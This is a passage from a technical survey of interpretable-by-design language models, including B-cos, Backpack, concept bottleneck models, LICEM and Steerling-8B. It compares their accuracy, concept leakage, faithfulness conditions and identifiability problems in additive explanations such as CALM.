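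The test would show less for text. In the example of the house, the position of "not" varies from passage to passage, so the masks alone might reveal nothing even if the generator always left the word out when the omission supported its answer. The test also doesn't examine the selector's weights. One could check those by giving all groups equal weight and counting how many predictions change. If most predictions changed, the classification would depend heavily on the weights.

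### Writing a whole network as a weighted sum

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole network as a linear function whose coefficients depend on the input. This gives every token a contribution without selecting groups.

Most steps in a language model already have this form. A common activation function called ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it multiplies each number by either 1 or 0. Attention adds up token vectors using weights that are known once the input is known. For any particular text, the steps combine into a single linear function:

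$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$$

The term $b(x)$ comes from constants that the layers add, and belongs to no token. A B-cos model has no such constants, so the output is exactly $\sum_i w_i(x) \cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the start of the network. The contribution of token $i$ is the term $w_i(x) \cdot x_i$.

An ordinary unit multiplies its input by a weight vector, and the result is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two. A second change, which gives B-cos networks their name, is to raise the size of that cosine to a power $B$. If one input has a cosine of 0.9 and another of equal length has 0.1, an ordinary unit's output is 9 times as large for the first, and a B-cos unit's output with $B = 1.5$ is 27 times as large. Raising the cosine to a power pushes training to match the weights to relevant patterns and concentrates the contributions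 on fewer tokens.

As with the other designs, an exact sum does not fix how the credit is divided among the words. The product $x_1 x_2$ can be read as linear in $x_1$ with coefficient $x_2$, which gives the first word all the credit, or as linear in $x_2$ with coefficient $x_1$, which gives it all to the second. A B-cos model's architecture determines which of the many possible divisions is used.

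Wang and colleagues converted BERT in this way and fine-tuned it on three tasks. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0% on film reviews, from 80.8% to 78.6% on hate speech, and by about one point on news topics. Further pretraining between conversion and fine-tuning raised the film review score to 92.9%. A large $B$ was harmful. With $B = 2.5$, the model flagged 74% of posts containing the word "black" as hateful, while ordinary BERT flagged 53% and the labels marked 49% as hateful.

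They measured faithfulness mainly by masking the tokens with the highest contributions and recording the average drop in the predicted class's probability. In another test, they joined two texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class came from the right text. The table compares B-cos with the best of six post-hoc methods applied to ordinary BERT:

| Dataset | Drop after masking, post-hoc | Drop after masking, B-cos | Share in the right text, post-hoc | Share in the right text, B-cos |
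|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

The results favour B-cos in five of the six comparisons, but the masking test compares explanations of two different models. If one model is more sensitive to masking, its explanations will score higher whatever their quality. The hate speech results give evidence of this, since a simple post-hoc method that multiplies each token's vector by its gradient scored 19.2 on ordinary BERT and 44.9 on the B-cos model. The B-cos contributions still beat that method by 15 points on the same model, so they seem to be better explanations, but the gain over ordinary BERT overstates how much better.

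A word's contribution in a B-cos model can change sign with its context. Wang and colleagues found that the phrase "not good" usually gets a sensible score as a whole, but "good" within it scores positive in some reviews and negative in others, even when the overall sentiment is the same.

### Fixed word senses with changing weights

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, restrict the effect of context more tightly. A Backpack model has several vectors for each word in its vocabulary, 16 in most of their tests, which they call senses. These vectors are the same in every text. To represent position $i$, the model adds up the senses of all the words it can use as context:

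$$o_i = \sum_{j} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

$C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$. An ordinary language model processes the whole sequence and supplies the nonnegative weights $\alpha_{\ell i j}$. A linear layer then converts $o_i$ into logits.

Because that layer is linear, each sense shifts the logits in a fixed direction, and context changes only the size of the shift. If a sense of "good" favours a positive review, no surrounding text can make it favour a negative one. The word's total contribution can still change sign, because context changes how much weight each sense gets. Suppose one sense of "good" adds 1.5 at full weight and another subtracts 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the word contributes +1.12, and with weights of 0.1 and 0.7, it contributes −0.41.

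Hewitt and colleagues tested Backpacks on predicting the next word, so their results don't show how accurate a Backpack text classifier would be. Their largest model had a perplexity of 20.1 on held-out web text, where lower is better, against 20.2 for an ordinary model the same size as its weighting network. The senses add 46 million parameters to that network's 124 million, so the Backpack needed 37% more to match the ordinary model. It did better on a test of long-range context but worse on a test of grammar, scoring 76.3% against 81.9%.

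Having several senses per word is essential. In shorter training runs with a smaller model, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Each additional sense gives the context more ways to change a word's effect, but gives a reader more terms to inspect.

The fixed directions let researchers edit the model. Hewitt and colleagues changed the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP instead of Apple, and the model then wrote about HP's MacBook. They also reduced gender bias in predictions about professions by shrinking one sense of words such as "nurse".

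### If another passage changes

These designs differ in what happens to one passage's contribution when someone edits a different part of the document:

| Model | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | The passage's score and its weight | Nothing |
| FRESH | Nothing, unless the excerpt stays the same | Whether the excerpt includes the passage, and its effect within the excerpt |
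| Sum-of-Parts | The score of any group whose words stay the same | The words in each group, and the group's weight |
| B-cos | Only the rule that contributions sum to the output | The size and sign of every token's contribution |
| Backpack | The direction in which each sense pushes | The weight of each sense, and so the sign of a word's total |

In K and colleagues' formula for CALM, each section's logits depend only on its own text, so a user can work out the effect of an edit from the edited section alone. In the other models, a passage's contribution doesn't show how much removing it would change the total. In the MultiRC example, group 3 contributes −0.8 after the edit, but removing it would raise the total by 1.0, from +0.1 to +1.1, because its weight would go back to the other groups.

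Fixed contributions also make errors easier to recognize. CALM's different scores for "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" must be a mistake in the model, since nothing else in the note can affect them. If a B-cos model gave the two phrases different contributions in two patients' notes, the cause might be the wording or anything else in the notes, and a developer would need further tests to tell which.

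In return, text-dependent weights can represent interactions that CALM cannot. How much accuracy they gain is unclear, because no published test compares all these models on the same data. MultiRC would be a good first dataset for such a test, since many of its questions require facts from several sentences. You et al. compared Sum-of-Parts with full-text BERT and with single excerpts, but not with a strict sum of sentence scores. That comparison would show how much of its accuracy comes from letting the weights vary.

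## Sums over concepts instead of passages

CALM and the other models described so far credit a prediction to pieces of text. But a restaurant owner may care less about which sentence of a review lowered its rating than about what the reviewer disliked. A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions in those terms. It first scores the text on a list of named properties, such as "complains about service", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If the last step is linear, the logit is

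$$z = b + \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(T)$$

where $T$ is the whole text, $s_k(T)$ is the score for concept $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, with concepts that experts had written by hand. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, automated it for text. In their Text Bottleneck Model, the language model GPT-4 both invents the concepts and scores them.

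### One review, step by step

Each concept in the Text Bottleneck Model is a question with a fixed set of answers. For menu variety, GPT-4 reads the review and answers "wide variety" (+1), "low variety" (−1), "uncertain" (0) or "not applicable" (0). *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses similar values, such as positive, negative or unknown for "Food".

An invented review reads, "Something for everyone on the menu, and I'll be sending friends here, but it was so loud we had to shout and the bill was a shock." The concepts below come from Ludan and colleagues' restaurant example, but the weights are invented. The task is to predict a star rating, so the sum is the rating itself instead of a logit.

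| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | | | 3.0 |
| Customer recommendation | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Food quality | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value for money | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Atmosphere | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Menu variety | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Predicted stars | | | 3.2 |

This last step is additive and exact. The weights are the same for every review, so they also show how much each concept matters in general. If someone decides that loud does not mean unpleasant and changes the atmosphere score to 0, the prediction rises by exactly 0.4. Researchers call changing a concept score in this way an intervention.

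GPT-4 scores each concept by reading the whole review, and how it arrives at a score is opaque. It also quotes the words that support each score, but the quotation comes from the same opaque model and may not be the reason for the score. As with the answers that Karthikeyan K and colleagues extract from clinical notes, the sum shows exactly how much each score contributes to the prediction, but not how much each passage does. However, because GPT-4 can use the entire text, it can take account of sarcasm or a remark three sentences later when it scores a concept. The sum misses only interactions between concepts.

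GPT-4 proposes the concepts one at a time. Suppose the list contains only atmosphere and food quality, and a three-star review and a five-star review praise both. The two reviews get identical scores, so the classifier must give them the same rating. Ludan and colleagues show GPT-4 such examples and ask for a new concept to separate them, such as menu variety. They keep the concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of the training data. After 30 rounds, the list has at most 30 concepts.

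### Accuracy of the Text Bottleneck Model

Ludan and colleagues tested the model on 12 datasets, most with 250 training and 250 test examples. The table shows averages over three sentiment classification tasks, three tasks with numerical ratings, and six other tasks such as sorting news by topic and detecting fake news.

| Model | Sentiment (accuracy, %) | Ratings (squared error) | Other tasks (accuracy, %) |
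|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 64.3 | 1.781 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 79.1 | 1.123 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT | 82.5 | 0.866 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted with up to 10 examples | 84.0 | 0.783 | 76.5 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6 | 0.671 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 90.0 | 0.593 | 82.3 |

On sentiment, the bottleneck does about as well as the best black box. Its lead over BERT is weak evidence of how much accuracy the design gives up, because 250 examples are too few to fine-tune BERT well. BERT scored 78.8% on Rotten Tomatoes in Ludan and colleagues' tests, compared with 87.5% in Singh and colleagues' tests. The bottleneck's lead over prompted GPT-4 comes almost entirely from a dataset of lines from poems (80.0% against 62.8%). On film and product reviews, the two are within a point of each other. A fairer comparison would be with GPT-4 fine-tuned on the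 same 250 examples, which Ludan and colleagues did not test.

The largest losses were on patents, where the bottleneck was 14 points behind the best model, and on fake news, where it was 19.5 points behind. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the concepts in these tasks depend on one another. For instance, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it. But GPT-4 also scored the fake news concepts badly. On the median concept, its answers matched those of human annotators for 89% of restaurant reviews but only 55% of news articles. One concept was whether an article's facts had been checked, which GPT-4 tried to judge without outside sources. Part of the loss on fake news therefore probably comes from inaccurate scores rather than from adding them.

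The bottleneck scored 86.4% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, close to the best black box's 86.8%, even though the task seems to need interactions. GPT-4 can compare the two sentences while scoring a single concept, so that concept's score can include the interaction between them.

### Learning the scores instead of asking for them

The Text Bottleneck Model is slow because GPT-4 has to answer a separate question for every concept and every text. For DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 560,000 training examples, a list of 476 concepts would need 267 million answers. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, instead train a small language model to produce all the scores in one pass:

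1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class separately.
2. A sentence embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, measures how similar each training text is to each concept. These similarities are provisional scores.
3. A correction step changes some of the scores, using the correct class of each text.
4. RoBERTa and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

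The accuracies are close to those of RoBERTa fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and on two datasets slightly higher:

| Accuracy (%) | SST2 | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction step | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| With the correction step | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The correction step closes nearly all of the gap, but it may damage the explanations. It sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept under a different class from the text's. If "delicious food" is listed under favourable reviews, for example, its target score becomes zero for an unfavourable review that says the food was delicious but the waiter was insulting. RoBERTa then learns to detect delicious food in favourable reviews, which partly requires predicting the class.

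Sun and colleagues say the step corrects inaccurate similarity scores, and it probably does correct some. They also asked people whether the texts that scored highest for a concept matched its name, and the ratings were better than for earlier methods. But the top texts for "delicious food" would be favourable reviews that praise the food, so raters would not see the problem, which would appear only in mixed reviews.

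### Concept leakage

Concept leakage means that a concept's score carries more information than its name says. It can occur even when the score is right about the concept. Imagine a classifier with a single concept, "complains about service", whose score $s$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The logit for a favourable review is $1 - 10s$, and training has produced these scores:

| Review | Score | Logit | Probability of favourable |
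|---|---|---|---|
| No complaints | 0.0 | +1 | 73% |
| Complains only about the food | 0.2 | −1 | 27% |
| Complains about the service | 0.9 | −8 | Below 1% |

All three scores are correct when rounded to yes or no, so a test of concept accuracy would show no errors. But the linear layer uses the small difference between 0.0 and 0.2 as information about the food. This makes the classifier more accurate than one that received only a yes or a no. It also makes the explanation of the second review false, because the explanation attributes a drop of 2 in the logit to a complaint about service that the review doesn't contain.

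The arithmetic remains correct, and lowering the score to 0 would raise the logit by exactly 2, but the concept is mislabelled. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" whose score also encodes gender. A user could predict the effect of changing that score and still misunderstand why the model produced its output.

Training on class labels encourages leakage when the list of concepts leaves out something useful, because the scores are then the only way to pass it on. The Text Bottleneck Model has less room for this because its scores take only three values and GPT-4 is not trained on the labels. A concept can still leak if it is nearly the same as the label. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% leaked in this way and 25% were redundant. On Yelp, adding the concept "Customer Recommendation" sharply reduced the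 error, perhaps partly because a customer's recommendation is close to a star rating.

A more complete list of concepts may reduce the hidden information in the concept scores. Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep adding important concepts that a small language model can identify. For images, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concept scores with a written caption and train a classifier on the caption alone. They describe this as free of leakage by construction. The classifier can't use anything outside the caption, but a caption that names the class would give away the answer just as a leaky concept does. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which reads concepts from several layers of a language model, cites earlier findings of a trade-off between accuracy, completeness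 and reliable interventions.

### LICEM and weights that depend on the text

A concept can matter more in one text than in another. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, give the example of a patient who calls a drug effective but mentions side effects, adding that most other medications cause them too. A bottleneck with fixed weights counts the side effects in full and predicts an unfavourable review. Their model, LICEM, calculates new weights and a new bias for each text:

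$$z_c = b_c(T) + \sum_k w_{ck}(T)\, s_k(T)$$

For this review, it gives the side effects a small weight and the drug's effectiveness a large one. Penalties during training keep the bias small and push many weights towards zero.

In the version that needs no human concept labels, the language model Mixtral 8x7B answers yes or no for each concept and also supplies a vector for the whole text. Small networks turn this vector into the weights and the bias. De Santis and colleagues report that LICEM matches the accuracy of black boxes. These are their results for that version, next to a bottleneck that uses Mixtral's answers with fixed weights:

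| Accuracy (%) | Black box | Fixed weights | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 88.8 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Italian social media comments | 80.0 | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Drug reviews | 63.7 | 47.4 | 65.9 |
| Posts about depression | 97.2 | 82.1 | 97.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 86.9 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| Types of question (TREC-50) | 86.3 | 45.7 | 80.0 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC-OOS) | 85.1 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
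| Bank customers' requests (Banking-77) | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.3 |

LICEM equals or beats the black box on the first five datasets but falls 2.5 to 8.2 points behind on the last three, which have many more classes. The black box, a small classifier trained on vectors from a frozen Mixtral, is also weaker than it could be. On IMDb, prompting Mixtral for the sentiment gave 95.1%, well above both trained models.

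On Banking-77, most of the information LICEM uses to identify the class must come through its weights and bias, which depend on the whole text. Mixtral's answers about the concepts contain little information about the class. With fixed weights, they identify the right class only 7.9% of the time, and a decision tree and a neural network do no better than 8.3% with the same answers. LICEM also uses these answers but reaches 89.3%. The contributions still add up exactly, but on this dataset they are mainly the output of another black box, labelled with concept names.

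On the three datasets with human concept labels, De Santis and colleagues replaced a growing share of the model's concept scores with the human ones. LICEM's accuracy rose more than the fixed-weight bottleneck's on all three. They also changed concepts one at a time and found that LICEM's predictions responded strongly, so they conclude that it should suffer less from leakage. But these datasets have only two to four concepts each, and their answers are informative even with fixed weights, so the tests don't establish how LICEM behaves on tasks like Banking-77.

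### A concept bottleneck inside a language model

The largest model of this kind is a text-generating language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept bottleneck, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Writing each token is a classification with about 100,000 classes, one for every token in the vocabulary, so each possible token has a logit. Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model at Guide Labs, ran all the tests of the model described below.

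An ordinary language model passes its final hidden state $h$, the vector for the current position, straight to a linear head. Steerling-8B first divides the vector into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers about 33,700 named concepts. Each has a learned vector $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second covers about 100,000 concepts that the model forms by itself, without names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave over. Because the head is linear, the logit of token $y$ splits in the same way, with $W_y$ as the head's weights for that token:

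$$z_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The split is exact for any scores, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. Whether it is informative depends on training. Madsen and colleagues train the named scores to match concept labels and the unnamed concepts to fit what the named ones miss. They penalize overlap between the two groups and randomly drop the residual during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. The final version sums only the 32 highest-scoring named concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unnamed ones, so each logit has at most 160 concept terms.

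No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the developers had a language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens. A label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but Steerling-8B scores every token. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$. For a passage of two tokens with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, this probability is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$.

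To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues began by giving the head the correct labels in place of the predicted scores, so that training to predict the next token could not push extra information into the scores. They gradually reduced these substitutions to half of the training steps, and later to none, because no labels are available when people use the model. Leakage is then possible again. Their measures check whether the scores match the labels and whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, but a score could pass both checks and still contain information beyond the concept it is named for.

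### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained series of smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. Some were ordinary models that write from left to right, and others filled in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. For each amount of compute $C$, they trained four to six model sizes, estimated the lowest achievable loss, and fitted a curve $L = aC^{\alpha}$ to the estimates. With the module, the exponent $\alpha$ changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others. They describe the increase in loss from the module as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with compute.

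The more negative exponent exaggerates how fast models with concepts improve. Madsen and colleagues point out that the list of concepts has a fixed size, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% at 8 billion. This makes the smallest models unusually poor and the curve too steep. They don't claim that models with concepts will eventually catch up, though the exponent taken literally implies it. The experiment gives no sign that the module hurts performance more as models grow, but it doesn't measure the effect at 8 billion parameters, because that model has no twin without the module. A more flexible curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

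At full size, the available comparison is with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models. It beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was nearly 16 points behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five similar models averaged 45.4%. All these competing models date from 2023 to early 2025.

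The concept module may not be the main reason for the gap, because Steerling-8B was also trained with less compute, and its first training corpus contained little mathematics and code.

### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts by taking the absolute size of each of the three parts of a logit:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

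The average was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction training. The announcement gives a figure of over 84%. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so they don't measure the share that people can understand. If the named concepts added 0.5 to a logit, the unnamed ones 3.0 and the residual 0.5, the share would be 87.5%, although the named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total. The formula also ignores signs, so two large parts that cancel raise the share.

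Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues built a smaller model without any residual, it lost enough ability that they kept the residual in the design. The two results are compatible because the finished model had been trained to work without its residual, but the residual was still available during training.

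### Does the model only look interpretable?

A forum post that shares the announcement's title, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the scores to match labels. The writer compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. The model could learn to produce scores that match the labels but have no causal effect on what it writes.

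This objection only partly applies to the architecture, because each concept's term is in the sum that produces the logit. Changing a concept's score therefore changes the logit, provided that the residual stays fixed. Recalculating the residual afterwards would cancel the change exactly. A term can also be too small to matter, or have a misleading name.

Madsen and colleagues' main evidence comes from steering, in which they add a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model writes. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model judged on scales from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well written the text was:

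| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out the concept slightly more than a prompt does, but produces worse writing. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They attribute this to the fact that the model had not been trained with such interventions, and the further training included short phases that trained it to respond to them. Those phases explain only part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, adding them raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14.

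These results are strong evidence that the concept vectors have an effect. However, the researchers added these concepts themselves, whereas an explanation lists concepts that were supposedly already at work. To test the explanation, researchers would need to remove a listed concept from ordinary writing and see whether the output changes by the amount its contribution implies and in the way its name implies.

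## Whether the contributions are faithful explanations

CALM automatically passes the kind of removal test that Steerling-8B's explanations still need, because removing one component's term from the sum changes the logit by exactly that component's contribution. No other term depends on that component, and the sum has no residual. You et al. describe such sums as "faithful-by-construction", but add that they are only as interpretable as the pieces of input whose contributions they add. Madsen et al. divide the question of faithfulness into five conditions, which makes it easier to see what the construction guarantees.

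### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

- **Nativeness:** the quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much the output will change if someone intervenes, for instance by deleting a word.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the inputs or internal values that the intervention creates.
- **Interpretation:** the description attached to each quantity is an accurate account of what it encodes.
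- **Coverage:** the quantities account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports what is left over.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. An explanation can have one kind without the other. For example, a leaky concept can have exactly the effect that the explanation lists but a misleading name.

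CALM fully meets two of the conditions. It has nativeness because each component's logits are terms in the sum, and full coverage because the contributions and the bias add up to the whole logit.

Whether a section's contribution correctly predicts a change in the model's output depends on the intervention. The prediction has to come from the explanation alone, without running the model again. The earlier patient with three sections had a final difference between the logits of −0.3, and the allergies section scored −0.6. Dropping the allergies term raises the final difference by 0.2, as the contribution predicts. Replacing the section's text with "N/A", which scored −0.3, raises it by only 0.1. The contribution doesn't predict this change, because the score for "N/A" is unknown until the backbone is run on it. Similarly, nobody could tell from the physical exam's score of +0.9 that an exam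 describing an alert patient with normal oxygen would score −0.9. For edits to the text, CALM guarantees only that the other terms stay the same.

Validity is less certain. If every admission note in the training data has a present illness section, the backbone has never learned to score an empty one. Among the 50 questions, "N/A" is a common answer for something like a lactate test, so CALM has learned what it implies. But almost every patient has a recorded age, so the score for an unknown age may be little more than extrapolation. This does less damage in CALM, where it affects only one term, than in a black box, where an unfamiliar gap can change how the network processes everything else. Madsen and colleagues train their model on text with masked positions so that it has already encountered missing information. CALM could similarly be trained with random sections replaced by a fixed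 marker, but K and colleagues don't describe doing this.

Interpretation is CALM's weakest point, because a label such as "physical exam" identifies only the source of the text. A network with up to 8 billion parameters, as opaque as any other language model, turns that text into a number. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that their definition guarantees answers to specified questions and does not make the whole model understandable. For CALM, the guarantee covers how much each section added. Explaining why it added that much is still left to post-hoc methods, although they would have only one section to explain at a time.

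### What a user can read from CALM

K and colleagues illustrate CALM's explanations with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, mostly on the 50 questions and answers. They plot a patient's five highest and five lowest contributions. Chronic conditions and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding raised one patient's risk, and the answers about substance use and heart rate lowered it. For another, a history of cancer and immunosuppressive drugs raised the risk, while substance use and neurological deficits lowered it. One of the two patients died and the other went home. The plots leave out 40 of the 50 contributions, which could together outweigh the ten shown.

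The second display is a risk curve for each question, modelled on those of a generalized additive model. Since free text has no natural axis, K and colleagues take the 20 most frequent answers to a question and choose five that span the range of scores. Estimated risk rises with age, and "Unresponsive" scores higher than "Awake and alert". Among reasons for admission, abdominal pain scores higher than seizures or vomiting blood.

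One of these curves showed that "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" had different risk scores. The term for that question therefore depends on wording as well as breathing, so its label doesn't fully describe it. This is a failure of interpretation in Madsen and colleagues' sense, and an exact sum does not prevent it.

Finding the error was partly luck, since both wordings had to be common enough to appear on the plot. A more systematic check would be to rewrite each answer in several equivalent ways and compare the spread of their scores with the score differences between answers that mean different things. K and colleagues don't report such a check, so it is unclear how much of a typical contribution reflects wording.

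The third display ranks components by their influence over all $N$ patients. If $d_{i,n}$ is the logit for death minus the logit for survival that component $i$ produces for patient $n$, then

$$\text{Influence}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_{i,n}|$$

By this measure, age and the reason for admission are the most influential of the 50 answers. A flaw in the formula could explain why allergies ranked second among the eight sections.

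### Constants that can move between components

As in any additive model, constants $a_1, \dots, a_M$ can move between CALM's terms and its bias without changing a prediction:

$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \ell_i + b = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(\ell_i + a_i) + \Bigl(b - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i a_i\Bigr)$$

Training compares only the final probabilities with the outcomes, so it can't distinguish between two versions that give the same probabilities. Statisticians call this a lack of identification.

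The influence formula averages absolute values without first removing such constants. Here are three invented components, with their scores for four patients:

| Component | Scores | Published influence | Influence after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −3, −3, −3, −1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Component A ranks above B even though it gives every patient the same score. Centring each component's scores at zero before ranking fixes this, and additive models for tabular data usually do so. The average absolute value then measures how much a component's scores vary between patients. In the example, the ranking changes from C, A, B to B, C, A.

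Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that Agarwal and colleagues suggested this centred measure for neural additive models. The tabular model in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* follows the same convention, although it has several curves for each feature. It centres a feature's curves jointly, because centring each one separately would erase real differences between them.

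K and colleagues don't report the components' averages, so we can't tell whether allergies would still rank second after centring. The allergies text may separate patients, or its term may be a large and nearly constant number. The patient plots are ambiguous in the same way, because the substance use term lowered both patients' risk, as it would if it were negative for almost everyone.

Centring also requires choosing a population. Suppose the exam's score is 1 higher for drowsy patients, and 40% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive are drowsy. In CALM's balanced training data, 25% of patients are drowsy, so an alert patient's centred score is −0.25. Among ordinary patients, of whom about 10% die, 13% are drowsy, so an alert patient's centred score is −0.13. The difference between an alert and a drowsy patient is 1 in both cases. A centred contribution is a comparison with an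 average patient, so the explanation should include the population used for that average.

### Pair terms can absorb single effects

CALM², which adds a term for every pair of components, has a further identification problem. A pair term can contain any function of one component alone, so a single component's effect can be moved into the pair term without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, using logical functions of two yes-or-no variables.

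Their example of a function that requires both conditions fits the earlier insurance claims. Suppose that the log-odds of fraud rise by 4 if the policy is new and the car is destroyed, and otherwise stay the same. These two models make identical predictions:

| Term | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | +1 |
| Policy | 0 | +1 if new, −1 if old |
| Damage | 0 | +1 if destroyed, −1 if not |
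| Pair | +4 if both conditions hold, otherwise 0 | +1 if both or neither hold, −1 if only one does |

For a new policy and a destroyed car, model B gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. With only one of the conditions it gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and with neither it gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Someone reading model A would conclude that the age of the policy has no effect of its own, while someone reading model B would conclude that it does.

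Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by letting a pair term contain only what a sum of single terms cannot express. If all four combinations are equally common, this gives model B. Their procedure writes each pair term as a table and moves the average of every row and column into the single terms, repeating until all the averages are zero. On several real datasets, the effects before this step contradicted those after it. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) also requires every term to have a mean of zero and every interaction to be uncorrelated with the single effects inside it.

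Free text can't be listed in a table, but the form of CALM²'s pair terms offers a shortcut. Let $u = U_i h_i$ and $v = U_j h_j$ be the short vectors for two components, with averages $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ over the patients. Then

$$W(u \odot v) = W\bigl((u-\bar u)\odot(v-\bar v)\bigr) + W(u \odot \bar v) + W(\bar u \odot v) - W(\bar u \odot \bar v)$$

The second term on the right depends only on component $i$ and the third only on component $j$, so both belong with the single terms. The last is a constant, and what remains is the interaction. This version treats the two components as independent, whereas Lengerich and colleagues' method can weight each combination by how often it occurs. K and colleagues' description of CALM² includes no step that separates single-component effects from interactions, so a large number in one of its heat maps may be partly or wholly the effect of one section.

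### When two components repeat a fact

Centring cannot settle how to divide credit between components that repeat each other. Suppose that whenever the medical history mentions cancer, the present illness section does too, and that cancer raises the final log-odds by 1.4. Three training runs might divide this effect as follows:

| Run | Medical history | Present illness | Both mention cancer | Only medical history does |
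|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| 3 | +2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +2.0 |

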